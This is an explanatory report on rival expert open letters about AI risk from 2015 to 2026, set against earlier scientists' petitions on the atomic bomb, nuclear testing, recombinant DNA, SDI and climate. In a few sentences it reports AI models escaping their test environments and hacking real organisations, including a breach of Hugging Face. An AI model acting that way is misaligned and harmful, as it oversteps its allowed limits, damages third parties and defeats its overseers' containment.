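# What competing expert open letters reveal about disagreement over AI risk

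## What is an expert open letter, and which letters on AI oppose each other?

An open letter is a public text with named signers, addressed to a government, a company or the general public. An expert open letter draws its authority from the signers' actual or presumed knowledge. Open letters took hold in artificial intelligence in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered researchers' signatures for one letter on research priorities and another against autonomous weapons. The arguments began in March 2023, when FLI published a call for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and critics responded within days. Since then, researchers, executives, economists and company staff have signed rival letters that urge incompatible policies or contradict each other's accounts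 of the risk.

The most important features to compare in rival letters are the request, meaning the specific action the signers want, and the framing, meaning the harm, comparison and remedy the drafters emphasize. A letter can frame a risk dramatically but request little. For example, in May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but asked only that the world treat it as "a global priority".

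An open letter also differs from a survey in that its organisers choose the text and whom to approach, rather than drawing a sample. The public sees who signed but not who declined.

### How organisers make a letter

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the 2023 pause letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signers learned of the text only when they were asked to sign it, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). So a letter's exact words are evidence of what a few drafters think, and of what the other signers found acceptable enough to sign.

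Organisers usually approach a group of first signers before publication, often under an embargo, and then open a web form to others. This went wrong with the pause letter when someone shared it on social media early and pranksters filled in the form. Gorrell reports in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that the names of Sam Altman and Bill Gates were at the top of the list before release. FLI removed both as fakes and tightened its vetting, but Altman's name appeared again, followed by the rapper Ja Rule's. FLI then stopped displaying new names, at a little over 1,100, while its checkers caught up.

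Checks on signatures have improved. The Future of Life Institute now confirms each email address, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a person review every entry. It marks a name as "verified" only after direct contact or a public declaration by the signer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* describes using email confirmation or personal contact to verify signers of the one-sentence statement of May 2023. These steps establish a signer's identity, but readers still have to judge the signer's expertise from a job title.

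Some signers stay anonymous, including six of the 13 current and former AI company employees behind *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), as The Hill reported. Organisations also sign open letters. Microsoft gathered only companies and other institutions as signers of its July 2026 letter in favour of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Unions and faith groups endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). A company's signature reflects its management's decision and doesn't show how many of its staff agree.

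Signature counts on open letters can change daily, so a count is of little use without a date. "Pacing the Frontier" is a July 2026 petition by employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general models. It had 1,134 signers on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). A November 2026 statement against Anthropic had about 430 names on its second day (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*) and more than 1,000 five days later (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

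Signature counts do not always measure the same thing. The website of the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Statement on Superintelligence* lists 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while an index of letters on FLI's own site lists 134,015 for the same statement. Neither figure is dated. On 31 March 2023, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 signatures on the pause letter. The FAQ that FLI first posted that day, and kept updating, reports over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signatories.

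### What a signature can do

At its simplest, a signature states a belief, but signers don't always fully agree with the letter they sign. FLI conceded that not everyone who signed its letter agreed with it "a hundred percent". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, collected comments from people who signed the pacing petition. The list counts each signer once, but their views differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" in which survival requires a coordinated slowdown, while a colleague who goes by viemccoy wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping".

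Signatures also show others that many people share a belief, which matters when people have kept their worries private. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. People then risk less by speaking up. The declared purpose of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is to create this common knowledge. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced concern only in private. Anonymous signatures help less because a worried researcher cannot look up who signed.

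Signers' reputations also matter. AI researchers such as Judea Pearl and Thomas Dietterich signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the November 2026 text against Anthropic, and so did a Nobel laureate in physics and several Fields medallists in mathematics. The physicist and the mathematicians earned their prestige through work that gives them no special insight into how an AI company behaves. Officials may still find such names useful. A reader who sometimes speaks to policymakers commented under Mowshowitz's post that public signals of this kind "give them cover" to act.

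Finally, signers can threaten to withhold work that their employer needs. In November 2023 most of OpenAI's staff told the board that they might leave unless it resigned and brought back Altman, whom it had just dismissed as chief executive. Another of Mowshowitz's readers cited that letter as the model of an effective one, because it put pressure on management, and doubted that the pacing petition would change US policy. The comparison is fair up to a point, since OpenAI's board could not run the company without its staff, whereas the pacing signers addressed the government and threatened nothing. Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not even ask their own employers to slow down now.

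### Why stronger wording costs signers

A careful person signs an open letter only if they can accept every clause. Adding a clause can therefore reduce the number of people willing to sign, and will rarely increase it unless the clause softens another part of the letter. Using a firmer verb can also reduce the number.

Organisers write their letters with this in mind. "We Must Act Now", a July 2026 statement by economists, drew more than 200 first signers, including 16 Nobel laureates, and nearly 2,000 names within days. The signers ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes this breadth to the text, which the organisers kept "tight and vague". But because the statement names no policy, it is hard to defend against critics such as John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution, who mocked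 the idea that policymakers should act "before they have any idea what they're doing".

The best public record of the bargaining concerns the pacing petition. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as likely to kill everyone, went through it clause by clause. The petition said that society "may need the option to buy time". Soares wanted an option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred Soares's version on the merits but backed the softer text because he thought the word "stop" would have lost many signers. Soares also picked out the phrase "address emerging risks", which a reader could take to mean today's security failures while a signer could mean the replacement of humanity. That ambiguity allowed people with different fears to sign the same text, so a signature does not show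 which fear the signer holds.

In October 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball attacked the superintelligence statement, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* recounts Ball's argument that any workable version of that policy "would not feel nice to sign". Nine months later Ball, who was by then at OpenAI, signed the pacing petition, which calls only for preparing the tools for a slowdown.

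The number of signers can completely hide the loss of people put off by a letter's strong wording. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that the extinction statement had more than 350 signers on its first day, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The superintelligence statement asked for far more and soon had almost 65,000 signers. But the Future of Life Institute's list of notable signers included researchers at those companies and none of their chief executives. The stronger wording drove away people with something to lose by signing, while signers from the general public more than replaced them.

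### The main letters, 2015 to 2026

Few open letters on AI respond to another letter. In the table, "direct reply" means that a letter responds to a particular earlier text. "Conflicts" means that two texts disagree in their requests or their accounts of risk, whether or not either was written with the other in mind.

| Date | Letter | Organiser | Ask | Signers | Letter it opposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
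| Jan 2015 | Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial AI | FLI | More research on making AI reliable and beneficial | Individuals | None |
| Jul 2015 | Autonomous Weapons | FLI | Ban offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control | Individuals | None |
| 22 Mar 2023 | Pause Giant AI Experiments | Future of Life Institute | Six-month pause in training systems above GPT-4 | Individuals | None |
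| 31 Mar 2023 | Statement by the "Stochastic Parrots" authors | Distributed AI Research Institute | Regulate companies for harms that AI already does | Individuals | **Direct reply** to the pause letter |
| 30 May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Center for AI Safety | Make extinction risk a global priority | Individuals | None |
| Jul 2023 | AI as a force for good | BCS, the UK's institute for computing | Professional standards; reject talk of an existential threat | Individuals | Conflicts with Statement on AI Risk |
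| 25 Oct 2023 | AI Licensing for a Better Future | Future of Life Institute, Encode Justice | Three US policies on current and future harms | Organisations | None |
| 31 Oct 2023 | Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness | Mozilla | Protect open AI development | Individuals | Conflicts with the licensing letter |
| Nov 2023 | OpenAI staff to the board | OpenAI employees | Board to resign and reinstate Altman | Individuals | None |
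| 14 Feb 2024 | Long-view leadership on existential threats | The Elders, Future of Life Institute | Act on climate, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI | Individuals | None |
| 4 Jun 2024 | *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | Current and former AI company staff | Let staff criticise and report risks without retaliation | Individuals | None |
| Aug 2024 | Letter for California's AI safety bill, SB 1047 | Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell | Pass the bill | Individuals | Conflicts with academics' letters against the bill |
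| 22 Oct 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until science and the public agree | Individuals | None |
| Mar 2026 | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Coalition including FLI | Keep humans in charge of AI | Both | None |
| 13 Jul 2026 | We Must Act Now | Erik Brynjolfsson and other economists | Study AI's economics; build institutions to steer it | Individuals | None |
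| 24 Jul 2026 | Open Weights and American AI Leadership | Microsoft | Avoid premature limits on open models | Organisations | None; aimed at a possible ban |
| 27 Jul 2026 | Our position on open-weights models | Anthropic | Mandatory safety tests; curbs on copying models | One company | **Direct reply** to Open Weights |
| 28 Jul 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | Guidelight AI Standards, Encode AI | Build tools to pace AI internationally | Individuals | Conflicts in part with Open Weights |
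| 18 Nov 2026 | *The MisAnthropic Statement* | Center for AI Safety | Reject Anthropic's claim to be a safe company | Individuals | None; aimed at a company |

Anthropic's text of 27 July is technically a company post, but the table includes it because it was written in response to a letter. The dispute was over distillation, the training of one model on another's output. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) defends the technique as widely used and legitimate, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a crackdown on its industrial-scale use.

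The pacing petition, published a day later, is harder to classify. It does not mention open weights. But Microsoft and its co-signers accepted in the earlier letter that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public, and any scheme to pace the whole frontier would have to deal with that. OpenAI and Meta signed the earlier letter as companies, while their chief scientists signed the petition.

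### Four signs that a letter had influence

Organisers like to credit their letters with influencing decisions, and officials seldom explain what persuaded them. Four signs, each weak by itself, help to judge a claim of influence: the letter came before the decision, the decision-makers cited it, its wording or request reappears in the decision, and other causes explain the decision less well.

A letter can easily come out before a policy without influencing it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that when the July 2026 letters came out, the Trump administration was already close to issuing a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models. If the administration had issued it a week later, the letters would have come first but might not have affected it.

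Citation is better evidence, though politicians also cite letters to support views they already hold. In *STATEMENT: Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026), Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the petition a week after its release, but his case for mandatory rules began with AI models that had escaped their test environments and hacked real organisations.

In September 2026, the sponsors of state AI safety laws called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which clearly echoes the petition. But Nolan reported that Anthropic had argued in June that the world lacked the tools to deliberately pace AI, so the lawmakers and the petition's drafters may have drawn on the same source.

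Ruling out other causes is the hardest test. In July 2026, days before the petition, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traced the momentum for a slowdown to a summer of unsettling leaps in capability. If Washington does build pacing tools, the breach will explain the decision at least as well as the petition does. Even if no other cause were visible, one could still exist, because lobbying leaves few public traces. Altman, for example, had also discussed such tools privately with the White House, according to Axios.

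## What did petitions by the scientists who built a technology achieve before AI?

Scientists petitioned governments about technologies from their own fields long before AI. The older cases are easier to judge than recent ones because archives now hold the officials' memos, so historians can often trace how the government handled a petition. Four American cases from 1945 to 1986 had very different outcomes. Officials filed one petition away without showing it to the president, while another text stopped a line of research almost at once.

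### The atomic bomb, 1945

By June 1945 the scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory had finished most of their work for the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb. Germany, the rival they had feared, had surrendered. When they learned that government advisers wanted to drop the bomb on Japan without warning, seven of them formed a committee under the physicist James Franck and wrote a secret report opposing the plan.

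Franck, Hughes and colleagues argued in *The Franck Report* (1945) that neither secrecy nor control of uranium could keep the bomb from other countries for more than a few years. After that, only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and a surprise attack would destroy the trust such an agreement needed. They therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If an agreement was hopeless, they added, America should reveal the bomb as late as possible, because its rivals would start racing as soon as they knew it worked.

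Officials had already considered a demonstration. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*, the physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested one on 31 May to the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson. The committee rejected the idea because the bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and the weapon would lose its shock value.

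Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, sent the Franck group's report to Stimson on 12 June, and Stimson asked four senior physicists for their view: Compton himself, Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer. On 16 June they replied that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". But Yoshida and von Hippel (2016), in *Why the United States Did Not Demonstrate the Bomb's Power*, point out that the four answered a different question from the one Franck's committee had raised. They considered whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender, while the committee wanted to show the bomb to America's allies to prepare for arms control after the war. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data, doubts that physicists were the right people to judge whether Japan would surrender, since they knew little of Japanese politics and did not see the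 intercepted messages. He also cites letters suggesting that Lawrence had at first disagreed with the other three.

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then tried to reach President Truman directly. Szilard had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and drafted the letter from Albert Einstein that helped to start the American bomb project. His first version, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman to rule out the bomb "in the present phase of the war", and 59 colleagues at Chicago signed it. He rewrote it to broaden support, and the final text of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, and to weigh the moral responsibilities even then. Although this request was much weaker, it had 70 signers, including Szilard,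 only about a dozen more than the first version.

Other versions of the petition circulated too. Howard Gest signed one at the project's site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, a memoir that draws on his later search of the files, he counted about 152 signers across three petitions. Of these, 67 signed at Oak Ridge, where the text asked for a demonstration of the bomb before its use. At Los Alamos, where scientists were assembling the bomb, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating the petition. Teller later recalled Oppenheimer arguing that scientists had "no business to meddle in political pressure of that kind", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

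Compton also had the Chicago scientists polled that month, which makes this a rare case where a petition and a vote on the same question survive side by side. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 secret ballots:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way that is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
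| Give an experimental demonstration in the US before Japanese representatives, then a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides could claim this result. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who forwarded the papers, added the first two rows and found 61% in favour of military use. *U.S. News & World Report* added the second and third rows in 1960 and found 72% in favour of a demonstration first. "Military demonstration" could mean a harmless explosion near Tokyo or an attack on a real target, and nobody asked the 69 people who voted for it which they meant. Wellerstein thinks Compton meant an attack on a real target when he used the phrase in his note to Stimson.

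The petition never reached Truman. Szilard gave it to Compton on 19 July, Compton passed it to Nichols, and Nichols sent it on 25 July to General Leslie Groves, the project's military head. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's on 1 August, five days before the attack on Hiroshima, and Stimson's assistant put it in a secret file. Gest found the explanation in an Army captain's memo of May 1946. The captain wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had had their say through the four physicists, so forwarding the petition would serve "no useful purpose". Truman later told an adviser, Clark Clifford, that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not suffice.

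The petition shows almost none of the four signs of influence. It came after the decision, and no decision-maker cited it. Part of what it requested did happen. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan's government rebuffed them. But the terms did not mention the bomb, and the Army still had the petition when the Allies published them. If those files had stayed closed, a historian might easily have credited Szilard with getting the terms published.

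Scientists who signed faced consequences. On 4 July Groves was already writing to Winston Churchill's scientific adviser for evidence against Szilard (Groves 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence*). Officials later sorted the signers into lists of "Important" and "Not Important", and few of them kept working on weapons after the war.

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed the Franck Report in May 1946, and Yoshida and von Hippel call it the seminal document on nuclear arms control. Franck's committee had predicted that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The signers predicted the technology well, but this did not help them in 1945, when the officials who disagreed were mainly thinking about how to end the war.

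### Nuclear testing, 1957 to 1963

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Linus Pauling wrote his appeal on 15 May 1957 with the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon. Pauling had not worked on the bomb, but some of the signers had. In a letter seeking more names, he told colleagues that "no organization was involved" (Pauling, 1957). More than 2,000 American scientists signed within weeks. Pauling then took the appeal abroad, and on 13 January 1958 he submitted it to the United Nations with 9,234 other signers, according to Oregon State University's archive catalogue.

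*An Appeal by American Scientists* (1957) called for an international agreement to stop all nuclear tests. It argued that radioactive fallout from each test harms people everywhere, including children not yet born, and that an agreement would be easiest while only three countries had the bomb. It presented a test ban as a first step towards abolishing nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower complained of "scientists that seem to be out of their own field of competence", according to the National Library of Medicine.

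Teller, who had by then helped develop the hydrogen bomb, replied in February 1958 in a *Life* magazine article with the physicist Albert Latter. They wrote that worldwide fallout was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight, and that small doses of radiation might even be helpful. Ten days after the article's date, Teller and Pauling debated on live television. Pauling estimated that testing at the current rate would cause disease in 15,000 children a year through genetic mutations. *The Pauling-Teller Debate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how Pauling kept returning to such numbers while Teller talked about freedom and his native Hungary.

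Some of the dispute over the numbers came from different ways of counting. About 100 million children were born worldwide each year at the time, so Pauling's 15,000 would have been roughly one in 7,000. A person can call that a small risk or a large number of sick children. But Teller also argued that nobody had proved any harm at these doses, which was a disagreement about the science. Their deepest disagreement was over the Soviet Union. Teller thought giving up tests would give the Soviet Union an advantage, and no fallout estimate could have settled that question.

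Five years later, in August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The appeal was one of several demands for a ban that preceded the treaty. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had proposed a halt to nuclear testing in 1954, after fallout from an American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and Adlai Stevenson had campaigned for one in the 1956 presidential election.

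Evidence of fallout kept public attention on nuclear testing. Scientists found radioactive material in mothers' milk and in children's teeth and bones, which gave parents a stronger reason to care than a list of professors could. Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* describes a protest movement with 150 local chapters of the anti-nuclear group SANE, joined in 1961 by Women Strike for Peace. When President Kennedy presented the treaty on television, he said that the risk to children was "not a statistical issue", even if the numbers looked small. He did not name Pauling, but his position was close to Pauling's in the argument with Teller. But in 1961, when the government was debating whether to resume testing, TIME's *The Atom* reported that opponents within the government worried less about fallout than about losing support abroad.

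Advances in detection explain which tests the treaty banned much better than the appeal does. The Harvard Crimson reported that Kenneth Thimann, a Harvard biologist, had signed partly because he thought cheating "could be readily observed". Teller denied that this was true of small and underground tests. According to TIME's *The Atom*, a study led by the physicist Hans Bethe for Eisenhower found detection feasible, and in 1958 Eisenhower offered to halt testing for a year. The informal halt lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Negotiators never agreed on how many inspections it would take to tell underground tests from earthquakes, so in 1963 they banned the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory and left underground tests legal.

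The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 mattered more for the treaty's timing. It brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and made both leaders want an agreement they could reach quickly. Nikita Khrushchev also had much less to lose by signing once Soviet scientists could improve their weapons through underground testing.

The scientists therefore got much of the public health protection they wanted but little disarmament. The three signatories stopped releasing fallout into the air, though France and China continued, and all five countries kept developing bombs. Pauling's most plausible contribution was to make fallout a respectable scientific concern early on, when the government was playing it down. He received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1962. A Senate subcommittee had earlier demanded the names of the people who gathered signatures, and he refused because he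 feared reprisals against them, according to *Anti-Test Campaign*, a newspaper report of June 1960.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Other biologists raised similar fears at a 1973 conference, and the National Academy of Sciences then asked Berg to lead a committee.

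Berg and ten colleagues published their letter in *Science* and other journals in July 1974. The signers included James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new technique. The group asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and inserting DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. They urged caution with other animal DNA. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

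All of this happened within two years. Researchers observed the halt, with no known violations. The NIH created its committee in October 1974. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the halt with rules requiring more containment for experiments that seemed riskier. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, or biological, which meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants also agreed that nobody should yet attempt the most dangerous experiments. The NIH issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976.

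The agreement was hard to reach. Watson had changed his mind by the time of the meeting and opposed the restrictions. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, also opposed them because he feared that temporary rules would become law. According to several accounts, lawyers helped persuade the doubters in a session where they explained that researchers and their universities could be liable if someone got hurt.

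Judged by the four signs, this is by far the strongest case. The letter came before the policy, the NIH cited it when announcing the guidelines, and almost all of its requests appear in them. It's hard to find another cause that would have produced the same rules so soon, because hardly anyone outside the field knew of the technique before its inventors warned about it.

Historians have been more critical of who made the decision. Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), argued that the scientists defined the problem as one of laboratory safety, which they could solve themselves. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Journalists attended, but the public had no say, nor did the technicians and cleaners who would face the risks first. Sheldon Krimsky, in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), likewise traced how a small circle of experts set the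 terms of the debate. Senator Edward Kennedy had made the same complaint within months of the meeting, saying that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up some recombinant-DNA work at Harvard and MIT, and a board of residents with no expertise in the field studied the question for several months. The board let the research go ahead with some safeguards beyond the NIH's. This weakens the claim that only specialists could have handled the issue sensibly. Members of Congress proposed national laws in 1977 and 1978, but biologists lobbied hard against them and none passed. The NIH guidelines therefore bound researchers with NIH funding, while companies followed them voluntarily.

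Defenders of Asilomar reply that a broader agenda would have produced no agreement. They can also point out that the feared epidemics never came and that the NIH began to relax its rules in 1978. This safety record supports the scientists' later judgment that the technique was safer than they had feared. But Kennedy objected to their making the decision alone, and the safety record doesn't show that they had the right to do so.

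### The Strategic Defense Initiative, 1985 to 1986

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars" because many of its weapons would be in space. Two years later physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept SDI funding. The signers called the programme "ill-conceived and dangerous". They argued that no shield could reliably protect the population, and that trying to build one would speed up the arms race.

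By May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists, some 3,700 of them professors, had publicly pledged to refuse SDI money. The signatories included 57% of the faculty in the 20 leading physics departments. This percentage is far more informative than the raw count because it shows that most physicists in those departments had joined the boycott. The other 43% did not necessarily support SDI. Some may have disliked the programme but thought a boycott was wrong, and others may have ignored the form.

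The pledge's signers wanted to withhold their names as well as their work. James Ionson, who ran SDI's office for university research, had said openly that well-known academic researchers helped him sell the programme to Congress. Ionson replied that his office had received thousands of applications and could fund only a fraction of them. Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's head of research, went further, saying in 1986 that he didn't want the department's money going to its outspoken critics. On the other side, three physicists, Robert Jastrow, William Nierenberg and Frederick Seitz, had founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 to argue for missile defence. Seitz later lent his name to a petition against the Kyoto climate treaty.

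The boycott didn't stop SDI. Congress raised the budget from $1.4 billion in the 1985 financial year to more than $3 billion in 1987. It gave Reagan less than he asked for, but had done so since before the pledge. Most of the money went to military laboratories and aerospace companies, which could manage without university physicists. At a summit in Reykjavik five months after the organisers announced their totals, Reagan refused to confine SDI to the laboratory, even in return for deep cuts in nuclear weapons.

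A technical study probably did more damage to the programme's credibility than the pledge did. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society, some of whose members had access to secret data, concluded that it would take a decade or more of research just to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work. The government ended SDI in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and turned to defences against shorter-range missiles. The end of the Cold War explains that decision far better than the pledge does.

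### Why the biologists succeeded

The petitions that succeeded may have done so because the signers controlled what they wanted to stop, because they asked for little, or because officials were already looking for a way to act.

| Case | Could the signers stop it themselves? | How narrow was the request? | Did officials want a way to act? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard petition | No, the bomb was built | Narrow in its final form | No | None |
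| Test-ban appeal | No | Broad | Increasingly, after 1958 | Partial, five years later |
| Berg letter | Largely | Narrow | Yes | Nearly all |
| SDI pledge | Only their own part | Narrow for signers, broad in aim | No | Little or none |

Control over the research clearly helped Berg. The few laboratories that could do the experiments in 1974 mostly belonged to the signers or to people who knew them, and most depended on public money. The SDI physicists also controlled their own work and kept their promise, but others would take their place. A petition's success therefore depends on whether the signers can be replaced, and this can change as a field grows. Berg argued in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists must act before companies come to dominate a line of research, because afterwards it will be too late.

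The narrowness of a request explains less on its own. Szilard narrowed his to a condition Truman could have accepted without giving up the bomb, and it still failed. Pauling asked for far too much, and negotiators later adopted the part they could verify. A narrow request seems to help mainly when officials are willing to act but need to know what to do.

Officials' willingness to act fits the outcomes best, but it's also the easiest explanation to read into a success afterward. The NIH had no policy on recombinant DNA when Berg wrote, and the biologists themselves convinced its officials that they needed one. Eisenhower and Khrushchev, by contrast, had their own reasons for a halt in testing. With only four cases, all of them famous, it isn't possible to separate the effect of willingness from that of control. Both were present in the case of the Berg letter, and neither was fully present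 in the two clear failures. The biologists also had the advantage that no comparable group of experts was publicly asking for the opposite when they asked for a halt.

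## What happened when scientists signed opposing petitions?

In three later disputes, over climate change, dangerous virus experiments and COVID-19, scientists on both sides collected signatures. Governments and journalists had to make sense of large numbers of experts contradicting each other.

### Climate change, 1992 to 2010

The first pair of climate petitions conflicted less than people later assumed. In June 1992, organisers gave the Heidelberg Appeal to officials at the Earth Summit, a United Nations environment conference in Rio de Janeiro. Two Frenchmen had drafted the appeal after a conference on hazardous substances. DeSmog's *Heidelberg Appeal*, a page on a website that investigates opponents of climate policy, lists 264 initial signers and a later total of about 4,000. Kaufman reported in *Rio Document Spurs Debate* that the signers attacked an "irrational ideology" that questions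 technology and idealises nature. They did not directly mention climate change.

That November the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, published a warning from some 1,700 scientists, including most of the Nobel laureates in the sciences. The physicist Henry Kendall wrote the text, *1992 World Scientists' Warning to Humanity* (Kendall, 1992). He called for a move away from fossil fuels, an end to deforestation and a stable world population. He described predictions of warming as "still uncertain", with effects "ranging from tolerable to very severe", but thought the potential risks very great. A scientist could consistently sign both texts, and many Nobel laureates did. Opponents of climate policy still later cited the Heidelberg Appeal as a revolt against climate science.

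Arthur Robinson, a protein chemist who had co-founded the small Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, organised the Oregon Petition in 1998 to oppose the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to limit greenhouse gases. The signers declared that there was "no convincing scientific evidence" that human emissions would cause catastrophic heating in the foreseeable future. Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had helped to found the Marshall Institute and was a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote the covering letter. The mailing included an article laid out like a paper in the Academy's journal. Robinson had written it with his son and two other researchers, according to DeSmog's *Oregon Petition*. The Academy publicly disowned the mailing.

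Anyone with an undergraduate degree in any science could sign the petition, as Snopes noted in *Over 30,000 Scientists Declare Climate Change a Hoax?* By May 2008 nearly 32,000 people had signed, more than 9,000 of them with doctorates. The number of climate experts among them depends on who counts as one. The fact-checker PolitiFact put the share in climate-related fields at about 12%, which would be nearly 3,800 people. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate myths, found only 39 specialists in climate science.

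Few people checked the names. Snopes found almost no accountability for their authenticity, and PolitiFact noted that the list had circulated since 1998 without anyone reconfirming the signatures. Scientific American reporters looked for a random sample of 30 signers who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related field, and identified 26. Of those, 11 still agreed with the petition, six said they would no longer sign, three didn't remember it, one had died and five never replied.

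Robinson nevertheless used the total as a measure of scientific opinion. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had reported in 2007 that human emissions were very likely causing most of the recent warming. Science News' *When Is a Consensus on Climate Not a Consensus?* describes a press briefing at which Robinson offered his 30,000 names as proof that there was no scientific consensus behind this finding. A supporter, Dennis Avery (2008), boasted that the sceptics outnumbered the other side twelve to one.

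Both men left out how many people could have signed. Skeptical Science calculated that about 10.6 million Americans had earned a qualifying degree since the 1970–71 academic year, so the 31,487 signers at the time made up 0.29% of them. But that percentage doesn't measure scepticism either, because most of those graduates never received a petition card, and many who shared Robinson's view would have ignored one. If only 3% of the graduates had been sceptics, there would have been 318,000 potential signers, ten times as many as Robinson found. His total was therefore compatible with either overwhelming agreement or widespread doubt among science graduates.

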